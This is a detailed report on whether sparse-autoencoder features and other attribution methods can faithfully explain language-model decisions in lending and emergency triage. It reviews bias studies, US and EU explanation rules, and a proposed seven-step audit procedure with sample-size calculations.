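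The remaining case for SAEs is strongest where nobody has suitable labels. Marks used one to remove a gender cue from a classifier without data that isolates gender, although he acknowledges that deleting gendered words also worked well on that task. A lender can easily label files that mention missed payments, so a probe is probably better at detecting them. An SAE may be more useful for finding an influence the lender hadn't thought to look for, such as a postcode. The lender would then have to confirm that influence by ablation on the credit model.

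## What has been found in credit, triage and other clinical decisions?

Researchers have applied SAEs to invented loan sentences, company news, hospital notes and clinical-trial protocols. None of these studies tests whether a feature labelled on one model explains a credit or triage decision made by a separately trained model. The closest study, on racial bias in healthcare, applied SAEs trained on base models to the chat versions of the same models.

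### Fair-lending prompts, loan sentences and company news

In the earlier of two finance papers, *Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Golgoon, Filom and Ravi Kannan (2024) prompted GPT-2 small to identify possible violations of fair-lending law. They studied attention heads rather than SAE features, measuring how much each head contributed to the gap between the competing answers' scores, then copying activations between clean and altered prompts to see which heads mattered. Five heads in the last three layers stood out. These results locate part of the computation, but they don't provide a reason that a lender could give an applicant.

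Tatsat and Shater (2025), in *Beyond the Black Box*, ran a similar experiment on GPT-2 small with prompts about companies and markets, such as whether bond prices fall or rise when interest rates rise. In both papers, head 7 in layer 10 contributed positively and head 6 in layer 9 contributed negatively. The two tasks have little in common, so these heads may do something more general than either task.

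Most of Tatsat and Shater's SAE experiments apply a 16,384-feature dictionary to the Gemma 2B model it came from, so they don't transfer features between models. Only one experiment concerns loans. In it, Tatsat and Shater wrote a few biased sentences, noted which features were highly active on them, and calculated what share of the active features in a new text belonged to this group. The share was 0.36 to 0.41 for three biased sentences, including one that called a single mother with irregular income high-risk, and 0.25 and 0.28 for two neutral sentences.

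Five sentences are too few to set a threshold. The neutral sentences also score surprisingly high, which suggests that many of the "bias" features respond to loan language in general. More importantly, no model made a lending decision in this experiment. The system flags biased wording, so it would miss a biased refusal of a neutrally worded file.

A larger experiment used statements about companies that people had sorted into five grades from very negative to very positive. Tatsat and Shater asked Gemma to grade the statements, then repeated the test while steering with a feature for credit risk. Correct "very positive" grades rose from 654 to 953, and the number of neutral statements graded "somewhat positive" fell from 132 to 36. However, they didn't steer with a random direction or an unrelated feature for comparison. Either might have worked as well at the same strength, since it is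 not obvious why a credit-risk feature should make good news easier to recognise.

The feature's label is also untested as a description of what activates the feature. Tatsat and Shater obtained the label by steering the model while asking it to define a placeholder word, which tests how the feature affects output. Their other labels came from Neuronpedia, and some look odd on financial text. One of their top features for finance is labelled for medical conditions and cholesterol-lowering drugs, and its average activity is higher than that of a feature labelled for financial markets, funds and investments.

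### What gets lost when attributions become prose

Even if the lender identifies the right features, a person or a model still has to turn them into sentences. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, audited that step in a credit system without using an SAE. The decision model combined four tree-based models and a neural network, trained and tested on a public dataset of 32,581 loan applications. Two standard methods, SHAP and LIME, estimated how much each input raised or lowered the predicted risk of default. A small language model, phi-2, then wrote the explanation from the main contributions.

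The audited applicant was 34, rented a home, earned $92,000 and wanted to borrow the same amount for a venture. The system estimated a 94% risk of default.

| Input | Attribution | Written explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Loan amount | Raises risk (+0.330) | Not mentioned |
| Renting | Raises risk | Raises risk |
| Venture loan | Lowers risk (−0.072) | Raises risk |
| Income | Lowers risk (−0.057) | Raises risk |
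| Age | Lowers risk (−0.009) | Raises risk |

The explanation read fluently, but it reversed the direction of three of the four contributions it mentioned and left out the largest. Pratama and Tseng suspect that phi-2's general associations about credit overrode the numbers in its prompt. They audited only one case, so they can't estimate a failure rate, and a larger language model might do better. The case does show that restricting the prompt to calculated contributions doesn't guarantee an accurate explanation.

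The attributions were themselves unreliable. SHAP and LIME had eight of their top ten inputs in common, but the input ranked first by LIME was ranked eleventh by SHAP. Across 100 applicants, the more common direction of income's attribution appeared in just 53% of cases. So although the explanation contradicted the attributions, the attributions may not have described the decision model correctly either.

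A record of past default ranked sixteenth of 17 inputs in the combined model, although it was a leading predictor in a simpler one. Pratama and Tseng attribute this to the loan grade, which already reflects the applicant's credit history. An explanation that left out the past default could be accurate about the model yet mislead the applicant about why she got a poor grade. Similarly, if a loan file contains an internal credit grade, ablating an SAE feature for "recent missed payments" might barely change the recommendation because the missed payments have already lowered the grade.

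### A race feature in hospital notes

In *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) used the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B as decision models and applied SAEs trained on the base versions. The main text doesn't report how well those SAEs reconstructed the chat models' activations on hospital notes.

The old labels were often wrong for medical text. A feature labelled "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs" was active on heart-valve replacements. Another, labelled as highway development, was active on words such as "bypass" and concerned blood flow and dialysis. The features still behaved sensibly on medical text, but a hospital that trusted the labels would have explained a surgical case in terms of vehicle repair. Ahsan and Wallace wrote new labels from hospital notes, using the method of Paulo and colleagues.

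They then trained a classifier on feature activity to predict whether a patient had identified as Black or white. Only 4.3% of the notes stated the patient's race. In both models, the most predictive feature was one for African American identity, with an AUC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one. It was active on "African American" and on conditions more common among Black patients, but also on cocaine use, incarceration and gunshot wounds.

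This is the most useful kind of discovery in the applied studies because the feature's label didn't indicate the association, but it doesn't show that the models used race in a decision. To test that, Ahsan and Wallace steered with the feature while the models read 500 summaries of hospital stays and judged whether each patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the 2B model and 80 in the 9B model. Steering with a feature for white identity changed it by −1 and +9 points, respectively. The models' written reasoning never mentioned race as a factor.

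The comparison with the white feature makes it unlikely that steering just any feature strongly would have had this effect. But the figures overstate what happens with an ordinary note, because Ahsan and Wallace used 100 other summaries to choose a steering strength that gave a high rate of "yes" answers without a large loss of fluency.

### Removing race features in simple and realistic tasks

Ahsan and Wallace then tried to reduce bias by setting features to zero. In the simple task, they had a model invent 500 patients with a given condition and counted how many were Black. For comparison, they also tried prompting the model to avoid stereotypes.

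| Condition | Model | Unchanged | Anti-bias prompt | Feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 2B | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| Gestational hypertension | 2B | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 9B | 99% | 84% | 73% |

Removing one feature worked better than the prompt for all three conditions. Some of the change may come from the SAE's reconstruction error, because only the modified runs used the reconstructed activations.

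In the more realistic tasks, which used existing patient summaries and pain cases, the model had to decide whether a summary showed a risk of one of the same three conditions, or whether a patient in pain should get medication. Each case appeared twice, once with a Black patient and once with a white patient, and the researchers compared the log-odds of "yes". The patient's race made a statistically significant difference in all five combinations of task and model. For uterine fibroids, the log-odds were 0.51 higher for Black patients, so the odds of a "yes" were about 1.7 times as high. The 2B model was more likely to recommend pain medication for Black patients, which was not the expected direction.

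This time, removing features did little to reduce the gap. Ahsan and Wallace removed every feature whose new clinical label concerned race or ethnicity, seven in the 2B model and nine in the 9B model. The gap shrank by 0.05 for fibroids and 0.03 for gestational hypertension and didn't change in the other three tests. For fibroids, the odds of a "yes" would still have been about 1.6 times as high for Black patients. Removing race features from five layers at once worked no better. The anti-bias prompt reduced the gap in four of the five tests, but overcorrected in the cocaine test.

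Ahsan and Wallace suggest that information about race is spread across many clinical features in realistic notes. The SAE may also have missed some of that information, especially since it came from the base model and the decisions came from the chat model. The study can't distinguish between these explanations. An auditor who ablated the labelled race features and found almost no effect could wrongly conclude that race didn't matter, even though changing one word in the note had shown that it did.

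### An open model's features as evidence for a closed one

*SAE-Audit* (Shen, 2026) addresses the harder case of a closed decision model. The task is to predict a clinical trial's outcome, such as whether it will finish or stop early, from the plan registered before it starts. Shen treated the decision models, deepseek-v4-flash and GPT-5.6-terra, as black boxes. The SAE belongs to a third model, the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, which reads the trial plan but has no access to the decision models' activations.

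Shen had a language model name the Llama features, then trained a simple classifier on 6,000 past trials (about 1,100 for one task) to find which features went with which outcome. For a new trial, the system lists the active features in words, along with the outcome each one favours. For example, it reports that trials requiring laboratory confirmation of cancer "clearly more often ended in terminate". The decision model receives this list before giving its final answer.

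The lists raised deepseek's balanced accuracy by 9.6 to 12.0 points across five tasks, using the best version of the method for each task. A single version gained 9.1 points on average. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on the two possible outcomes, so guessing scores 50%. GPT-5.6-terra, tested on one task, improved from 62.9% to 68.1%, and to 70.8% with an extra step in which Shen also ran the SAE on analyses the model had written in several runs. Where the runs gave different answers, the system kept the answer whose analyses better fitted the evidence from past trials. When Shen reversed every line on the list, deepseek did 3 to 28 points worse than with no list.

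The reversal shows that the evidence influenced deepseek's answers, but only as text in the prompt. The Llama features don't explain why deepseek gave its first answer, or which of its own features led to the second. Despite its name, the method advises the decision model and doesn't audit its internal reasoning. A lender could use it to tell a rented, closed model that applicants with recent missed payments default more often, and might get better decisions. To cite missed payments as the reason for a refusal, the lender would still have to delete them from the file, along with the line of advice, and see whether the model changed its recommendation. The reversed lists also show that transferring labels is risky, because a wrong label would send wrong advice to a model that tends to follow it.

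Predictions from Shen's classifier can be explained exactly, because each active feature multiplies the odds by a fixed factor. For one rectal cancer trial, the classifier started from even odds of stopping early. Two of the five largest factors raised the odds by 25% each. The other three (0.65, 0.70 and 0.78) together cut them by about 65%, and the remaining features multiplied them by 1.92. The final odds were about 1.06, a 52% probability of stopping early. The feature names may still be inaccurate. The factor of 0.78, for example, belongs to a feature named "listing specific cancer subtypes or anatomical sites", but the passage that activated it most strongly was about limited legal capacity.

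Shen also tested whether the explanations cited text that affected the predictions. When the task was to predict early stopping, deleting the passages the classifier cited changed its prediction 2.6 times as much as deleting random passages. The ratios were 1.4 for deepseek and 1.2 for GPT-5.6-terra when they explained their own answers. When the task was to predict the number of participants, the ratios for all three were 1.8 to 1.9. Each test compares an explanation only with the model that produced it, so the classifier's good result doesn't apply to the closed models.

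### Are SAE features easier to name than neurons?

An SAE is worth using only if its features are easier to describe than other parts of the model. Shen compared SAE features with single neurons and random directions in the same Llama layer. One language model named each feature that the early-stopping classifier had selected, and a second used the names to answer yes or no in a detection test. A name passed if the correlation between those answers and the correct ones was at least 0.7. The standard test used the passages with the strongest activity, and the harder test also included passages with weak activity. Shen also looked separately for the best single feature for each of 167 attributes that experts had marked in trial criteria, such as pregnancy or allergy, and counted the attributes that were detected with an F1 score above 0.5.

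| | Passed standard test | Passed harder test | Expert attributes detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 46% | 25% | 58 |
| Neurons | 25% | 7% | 5 |
| Random directions | 20% | 4% | 19 |

The naming comparison is biased towards the SAE because the SAE's classifier could choose only from features whose names had passed an earlier test, while the neurons and random directions appear not to have been screened this way. The results for the expert attributes don't have this problem and also favour the SAE, so SAE features probably are easier to name.

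The absolute figures matter more for an audit. All the SAE features in the classifier had passed the earlier test on trial criteria, but when Shen had them named again and checked against new text, more than half failed the standard test. Three-quarters failed when the test included weak activity. A hospital that cited these features whenever they were active would often use a name that didn't fit.

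### Measured bias in emergency triage

Triage nurses commonly sort patients into five levels, from level 1, which needs immediate treatment, to level 5, which isn't urgent. In *Investigating LLMs in Clinical Triage*, Lee, Shang and colleagues (2025) gave seven language models 12 versions of the same emergency records, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial groups. They didn't use an SAE, and most of the models were closed. Turning on step-by-step reasoning for some models gave 11 set-ups. Race made a statistically significant difference in seven of these and sex in four. Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3-mini showed no significant effect of either. All seven models date from 2024 or early 2025, so current ones may behave differently.

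These are the average levels for some of the groups. A lower number means that the model treated the patient as more urgent.

| | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3 Haiku | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 3.05 | 2.78 | 2.52 |
| White women | 2.75 | 2.73 | 2.51 |
| Black men | 2.58 | 2.57 | 2.47 |
| Black women | 2.58 | 2.33 | 2.48 |
| Native Hawaiian women | 2.38 | 2.17 | 2.47 |

The medical facts were the same in every version, so the differences came from sex and race, though the results don't establish which group got the right level. An explanation that cited "chest pain" for both a white man and a Native Hawaiian woman could be correct about the chest pain and still omit why one was ranked above the other.

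Testing one characteristic at a time could also miss the bias. In GPT-4o mini, sex made a difference of 0.29 levels for white patients and none for Black patients. A hospital that removed a feature for "female" and averaged the result over all patients would underestimate the feature's effect on white patients. The hospital would need to repeat the test within each racial group.

Some effects are too small to find by examining a few patients' records. The largest gap between any two groups in Llama 3.1 70B was 0.06 levels, the gap that would result if about 6 records in 100 moved by one level. An auditor who compared versions of ten random records would then find no change more than half the time. Llama is also the only one of the seven models with open weights, so a hospital could ablate features only in Llama.

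Including past cases in the prompt creates another difficulty. On Korean emergency records, the most accurate method in the study added 40 similar past cases to the new patient's prompt and agreed with the experts' triage level 72% of the time. A "chest pain" feature might then be active because one of the 40 past patients had chest pain. The hospital would have to check which part of the prompt activated the feature before citing it as a reason for the new patient's level.

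## What do the rules on credit and triage require of an explanation?

The rules require different explanations for different people. A lender that refuses an applicant credit must give her the reasons for that particular refusal. A clinician needs enough information to check a recommendation, and a bank supervisor wants evidence that the bank understands its model. US credit law comes closest to requiring the true cause of a decision. None of the rules below appears to name or exclude sparse autoencoders.

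| Rule | Who is owed the explanation | What it must contain | Must it be the true cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | Applicant | The specific, principal reasons for refusal | Yes, but only at the level of factors such as missed payments |
| US guidance on bank models | Supervisor | Evidence that the bank has tested the model and knows its limits | No set standard |
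| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Person subject to an automated decision | How the system used her data to reach the result | It must describe the procedure actually applied |
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Lender or hospital using the system, and its staff | What they need to interpret the output correctly | Not expressly |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Applicant or patient | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Not expressly |
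| US law on clinical decision support | Clinician | The basis of the recommendation | Not expressly |

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination in lending, entitles refused applicants to specific reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender normally has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses her, it must either include the reasons in an adverse action notice or tell her that she can ask for them. The reasons must be the principal ones, and the lender can't just cite its internal standards or a failure to reach a qualifying score.

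The official interpretations published with Regulation B add that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. The lender can't leave out a principal reason just because the applicant might not see its relevance. For example, if the age of the car the applicant wanted to buy was a principal reason, the notice has to mention it. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough.

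This standard requires a lender to identify the factors that mattered, but it requires little detail about how they mattered. A lender could meet it without looking inside the model, for instance by changing facts in the file and recording how the recommendation changes. An explanation can also be faithful and still break the rule. Suppose missed payments raised the chance of refusal slightly, but debt, income, loan size and length of employment each raised it more. A notice that cited only missed payments would name a real influence but omit the principal reasons. Listing every influence wouldn't be a good solution either, since according to the interpretations, more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant.

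The interpretations also describe two ways to choose the principal reasons from a credit scoring system. Both select the factors on which the applicant's score falls furthest below the average. One uses the average for all applicants, and the other uses the average for applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. Other methods are acceptable if they give substantially similar results.

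Ablation alone isn't enough to make this comparison, as these invented figures show. Each number is how much ablating a feature lowers the log-odds of refusal.

| Feature | This applicant | Average for narrowly approved applicants | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Recent missed payments" | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| "High debt" | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

Ablation on the applicant's file alone ranks missed payments first. But missed payments count almost as much against narrowly approved applicants, so her debt sets her apart. A lender that chose its reasons by ablation would therefore need to run the same ablation on other applicants' files and check that the resulting ranking agrees with one of the official methods.

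The reasons a notice must give also depend on who made the decision. If a loan officer decides by judgement, the notice must give the factors the officer actually reviewed. The lender's model only recommends refusal, so if the officer ignores the recommendation and refuses the loan because of the applicant's debts, the model's features do not belong in the notice. If the officer accepts the recommendation, the notice probably has to give the factors behind it.

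### The withdrawn CFPB circulars

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, issued two circulars on how these duties apply to complex models. The first was *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). In announcing it, the CFPB (2022) confirmed that lenders must give specific reasons even when they rely on complex algorithms, including models too opaque for them to understand. A law firm's commentary on JD Supra concluded that the Act still applies to a lender that uses another company's model.

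A footnote to the 2022 circular came closer than any other US text described here to addressing methods like SAEs. It said that some lenders use "post-hoc" explanation methods, which are applied to a model after training. It added that these methods only approximate the model, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which may not be possible for less interpretable models. An SAE reconstruction is such an approximation, and a stitched SAE adds a second one.

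Under the second circular (CFPB, 2023), lenders can't rely on the checklist of reasons in Regulation B's sample forms if those reasons don't accurately and specifically identify why they refused credit. For example, if an algorithm refused an applicant because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate reason.

The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on May 12, 2025, the date that the CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) set for a large group of documents. The withdrawal didn't repeal the Act or Regulation B, so lenders still have a duty to give accurate and specific reasons, but they no longer have agency guidance that explicitly applies that duty to complex models. Venable's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025) points out that state regulators, courts and people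 suing lenders may have adopted positions from the withdrawn documents, so the reasoning could still matter in a dispute. The footnote's point about validation is sensible whatever its legal status, because a lender can't know that a reason is accurate without testing the method that produced it.

### What bank supervisors expect

For 15 years, the main US guidance on bank models was SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced it on April 17, 2026, with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*. Under the new guidance, a bank validates a model by assessing whether its design is sound, comparing its outputs with what later happened, and monitoring whether it keeps working as conditions change. For some models, the regulators suggest that "interpretability measures" may be a more practical way to assess the design than a review of its theory. They don't specify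 which measures to use or how accurate those measures must be.

The guidance has limited force. The regulators expect it to be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets, and a bank won't face supervisory criticism just for departing from it. More importantly for the loan example, a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI, so a language model that writes a recommendation is probably not covered. The SAE used to explain that model might be covered, though. The guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies, among other things, statistical theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. An SAE arguably fits that definition, and it isn't generative.

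The principles are still useful for judging a borrowed feature. The Federal Reserve and its partners warn that using a model beyond its intended purpose adds uncertainty and may call for further analysis. Using a dictionary trained on one model's web text to explain another model's loan decisions is a clear example. The guidance also covers vendor products. A bank should understand a product's design and check its performance even if the vendor doesn't share its code, data or methods.

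The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the same guidance in *Model Risk Management* (2026) and rescinded its 1997 bulletin on credit scoring models. It also announced that the agencies planned to ask for public comments on banks' use of AI, though they do not appear to have done so by December 2026. Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) quotes another OCC document, which listed a lack of explainability among the challenges of advanced AI and noted that the industry's approaches to validating such AI were still evolving.

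The OCC partly filled the gap on November 4, 2026, with *Super Intelligence*, which introduced a framework to help examiners evaluate banks' use of AI. The title is the federal government's current term for AI. The OCC intends the framework mainly for generative and agentic systems, including those used in credit decisions.

The framework treats explainability as one of several factors in a system's level of risk. According to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), examiners can consider whether an output can be traced to a rationale that is good enough for legal duties such as adverse action notices. A rationale that isn't good enough for the applicant would therefore also count against the bank with its supervisor. The OCC's examples put real-time credit decisions in the highest of four risk tiers and AI-assisted underwriting in the second. The lender's model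 would probably be in the second tier if a loan officer really makes the decision.

The OCC's framework creates no new duties. Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026) explains that a departure from it doesn't by itself justify a formal demand for correction. But a bank that rents its model can't pass the responsibility to the vendor. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) adds that the bank remains accountable even when the vendor has built the product on a model from another company, with which the bank may have no contract. The bank might then not know which model it needs to explain.

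Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, criticised the framework soon after its release, saying the OCC had ignored the fair-lending risks of algorithms that refuse credit without clear reasons (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants*, 2026). The Equal Credit Opportunity Act applies to such refusals regardless of the framework, but examiners who follow the framework may be less likely to look for them.

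### Automated decisions under the GDPR

In the European Union, Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. When it allows such a decision, for instance because a contract requires it or the person has consented, that person can generally ask for human intervention and contest the result. Article 15 entitles them to meaningful information about the logic involved.

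In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for lenders to avoid these duties by having a person approve each recommendation. In the case (C-634/21), the German credit agency SCHUFA calculated the probability that people would repay their debts, and lenders made the final decisions. The Court ruled that calculating this probability was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a recommendation that loan officers almost always follow may count as an automated decision even though an officer signs it.

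The Court ruled on what an explanation must contain in February 2025, in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to obtain the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this requirement. If the company claimed that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which would decide how much of it she could have.

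The Court also suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is a causal test, but it involves changing personal data, whereas ablating a feature changes a number inside the model. If ablating "recent missed payments" made refusal less likely, the lender still couldn't tell the applicant that paying on time would have had the same effect, because her payment history might also influence the model through other features. To find out, the lender would have to remove the missed payments from her file and run the model again.

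EU consumer credit rules add a more specific right. Directive 2023/2225, which member states had to apply from November 20, 2026, covers lenders that use automated processing of personal data to assess creditworthiness. A consumer can ask the lender for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. She can also give her own view and request a review. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this right applies even when the decision isn't solely automated.

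### The AI Act on credit and emergency triage

The EU's AI Act classes systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect financial fraud. It also classes systems for emergency patient triage as high-risk.

Article 13 requires the developer to make the system transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The developer must also supply instructions that describe, where applicable, the system's technical ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output. Because of the words "where applicable", this does not require every system to have an explanation tool.

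Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to interpret its output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools and methods available, and to disregard or override it. They should also be aware of the tendency to rely too much on automated output. A plausible but wrong label could make that tendency worse. For instance, a nurse who reads that a patient ranked low because of "minor injury" may be less inclined to reread the notes.

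Article 86 gives a person the right to ask a lender or hospital for a clear and meaningful explanation of a decision based on the output of one of these systems, if she considers that the decision harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, so it may matter more to patients than to borrowers. An explanation that invented the main elements could hardly be meaningful, but the article doesn't require the lender or hospital to trace them through the model's internal features.

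Most of these duties aren't yet in force. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the duties on listed uses such as credit and emergency triage to December 2, 2027. The duties on AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, now start on August 2, 2028. Because Article 86 covers only decisions based on high-risk systems, applicants and patients probably can't rely on it before the new dates.

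### Triage software as a medical device

In the US, the rules on triage depend instead on whether software that advises clinicians is a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, such software isn't a device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work with medical information, and it must support a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. The professional must also be able to review the basis of its recommendations independently, so that she doesn't have to rely primarily on them.

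The last condition makes explanation part of the test for whether software is regulated. FDA guidance on clinical decision support, revised in January 2026, recommends a plain-language description of the software's logic, its data and how the developer validated it. It also recommends that the software provide relevant information about the individual patient, including any missing or unexpected data. But software for emergency triage is likely to be a regulated device however good its explanations are because, according to the guidance, clinicians may not have time for an independent review when a decision is urgent.

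This explanation also serves a different purpose from an adverse action notice. A clinician who can read the patient's notes and the medical evidence for a recommendation may be able to judge whether it is right, even if the model reached it for some other reason. Such an explanation can therefore help her with one patient and still conceal a bias like those Lee and colleagues found in triage.

For software that counts as a medical device, the FDA focuses more on performance than on the internal causes of its outputs. In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, the FDA asks developers to describe the model, its inputs and outputs, its performance and known limitations. In 2024, the FDA and the Canadian and British regulators published principles that include a device's logic among the things to communicate, but only "when available".

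The EU's Medical Device Regulation likewise covers software whose developer intends it for purposes such as diagnosis or treatment. The regulation has four classes in rising order of risk (I, IIa, IIb and III), and software that informs these decisions is in at least class IIa. It moves to class IIb if a decision could cause a serious deterioration in health, and to class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Emergency triage software that falls under the regulation could easily reach class IIb or III. The developer must provide clinical evidence, risk controls and instructions for use, which an independent body usually checks. The regulation doesn't give patients a right to know why the software ranked them as it did. That right would have to come from the GDPR or Article 86 of the AI Act.

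### Why "feature 18,204 was active" isn't a reason

If the lender's adverse action notice stated that feature 18,204 was active, the statement would fail under Regulation B even if it were true. It would fail for much the same reason as "you did not reach our qualifying score", because it refers to the lender's system and doesn't identify anything about the applicant. Retraining the SAE could also change the feature's number, even if the credit model stayed the same. In the EU, the statement would be no more intelligible than the formula that the Court rejected in Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

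Replacing the number with its label, "recent missed payments", makes the wording acceptable. Regulation B's sample form includes a similar reason, "delinquent past or present credit obligations with others". The explanation must also be faithful, and missed payments must be one of the principal reasons for the decision. A label copied from another model doesn't establish either of these, but tests on the decision model can. A supervisor should have access to the evidence from those tests, although the applicant needs only the resulting reason.

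The tests could also show that a feature for the applicant's race influenced the refusal. Stating this in the notice would satisfy the duty to be accurate, but the refusal would still be unlawful under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. A postcode feature would raise a harder question, because a postcode isn't a protected characteristic but can stand in for one. If the lender instead cited "recent missed payments" because it sounded more acceptable, the notice would be inaccurate and the refusal might still be discriminatory.

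If the lender rents a closed model, it may have no features of that model to cite, and an open model's features aren't factors that the closed model used in its decision. If the lender also can't identify the principal reasons by changing the facts in the file, it can't send an accurate notice and shouldn't use the model to refuse applicants.

A triage nurse would need different support for the label, namely the passage in the notes that activated the feature. She could then see whether the patient has chest pain now, had it last year or denies having it. "Feature 18,204 was active" gives her nothing to review, and "chest pain" alone is only slightly better.

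## What should an auditor check before accepting a transferred explanation?

An auditor should accept "recent missed payments" as a reason for a refusal only after testing the feature on the credit model itself, using real loan files and pass thresholds set in advance. No published procedure appears to cover all of this for a transferred feature. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing research on how models work internally, describes many of the individual checks. The sequence below also draws on *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), which covers false findings, and *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026), which covers disagreement between analysts.

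### Seven steps, each of which can end in rejection

| Step | Reject the explanation if | Where the step comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Record the exact versions of the model, SAE, map and prompt | A second analyst can't reproduce the scores | Published (Lan and colleagues); the map and prompt are inferred additions |
| 2. Measure reconstruction on loan files | Using the reconstruction changes too many recommendations | Published measure; counting recommendations is inferred |
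| 3. Test the label on held-out files, by subgroup | Errors exceed the limit in any subgroup | Published (Lan and colleagues); the limit for each subgroup is inferred |
| 4. Compare with a native SAE and a second seed | Neither SAE has a feature, or a few features together, covering the same files | Published comparisons; the rejection rule is inferred |
| 5. Ablate the feature on real decisions, with controls | The controls have as large an effect | Published; its use on credit decisions is inferred |
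| 6. Report what stays unexplained | The unexplained part could outweigh the cited reason | Published reporting (*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*); the rejection rule is inferred |
| 7. Repeat after every change to the model | The new version fails any step | Published re-audits (Lan and colleagues); "every change" is inferred |

The order of the checks is also an inference. Most of the tests that take little work come first, so the lender doesn't run an ablation study on a feature with a wrong label. A feature that fails can still help the lender decide what to investigate, but the lender shouldn't cite it.

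### Versions and reconstruction

For step 1, Lan and colleagues recommend recording the model checkpoint, tokenizer, random seeds, hardware, code version and exact test set. For a transferred feature, the auditor should also record the SAE, its sparsity rule, the layer, any stitch and the number of bits per weight. The last item matters because Duan found that rounding weights could damage features while barely changing the model's predictions.

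An auditor should also check that the audit uses the same prompt format as the deployed system. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) audited models that return probabilities for a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. Putting two questions in one request rather than asking them separately changed 12–22% of yes-or-no answers from a model with 0.8 billion parameters, but only 0.1–0.2% from a 4-billion-parameter version. A lender that audits one question at a time but asks several at once in practice may therefore be auditing different decisions from the ones it makes.

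Even with a complete record, two computers can give slightly different numbers. Bal therefore requires result files to match byte for byte within one fixed software environment. In other environments, numbers must agree to within 0.01%, and counts that depend on a cut-off may differ by one. Without a rule like this, the lender could dismiss any mismatch as rounding.

For step 2, the lender should replace the activations with the SAE's reconstructions on a sample of loan files and count how many recommendations change. If 40 of 300 change, the SAE's errors alone alter 13% of the sampled recommendations. An average score such as the FVU, or a certificate for average prediction loss, could hide this.

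### How many files the label test needs

Suppose the feature activates correctly on every file in a test. The true failure rate could still be above zero, because the test may have missed the failures by chance. If the failure rate is $p$ and the $n$ files are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit on $p$ is the value that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

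| Files tested, no failures | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

One failure in 300 files raises the limit to 1.6%. To allow one failure and keep the limit at 1%, the lender would need to test 473 files, and it would have to choose that plan before starting. If it tested 300 files and discarded a failed one as "ambiguous", the 1% limit would no longer hold.

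Measuring precision and recall requires separate samples. To put an upper bound on the miss rate, the lender needs 300 files that mention a missed payment. If one file in ten does, the lender must read about 3,000 random files to find them. To put an upper bound on the share of activations that are false alarms, it needs a random 300 of the files that activate the feature, including those that activate it weakly.

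The files also have to be independent. If the lender writes 30 paraphrases for each of 10 applicants, and the feature tends to fail on all of an applicant's paraphrases or none, the test is closer to 10 independent cases than 300. With no failures in 10 independent cases, the failure rate could still be as high as 26%.

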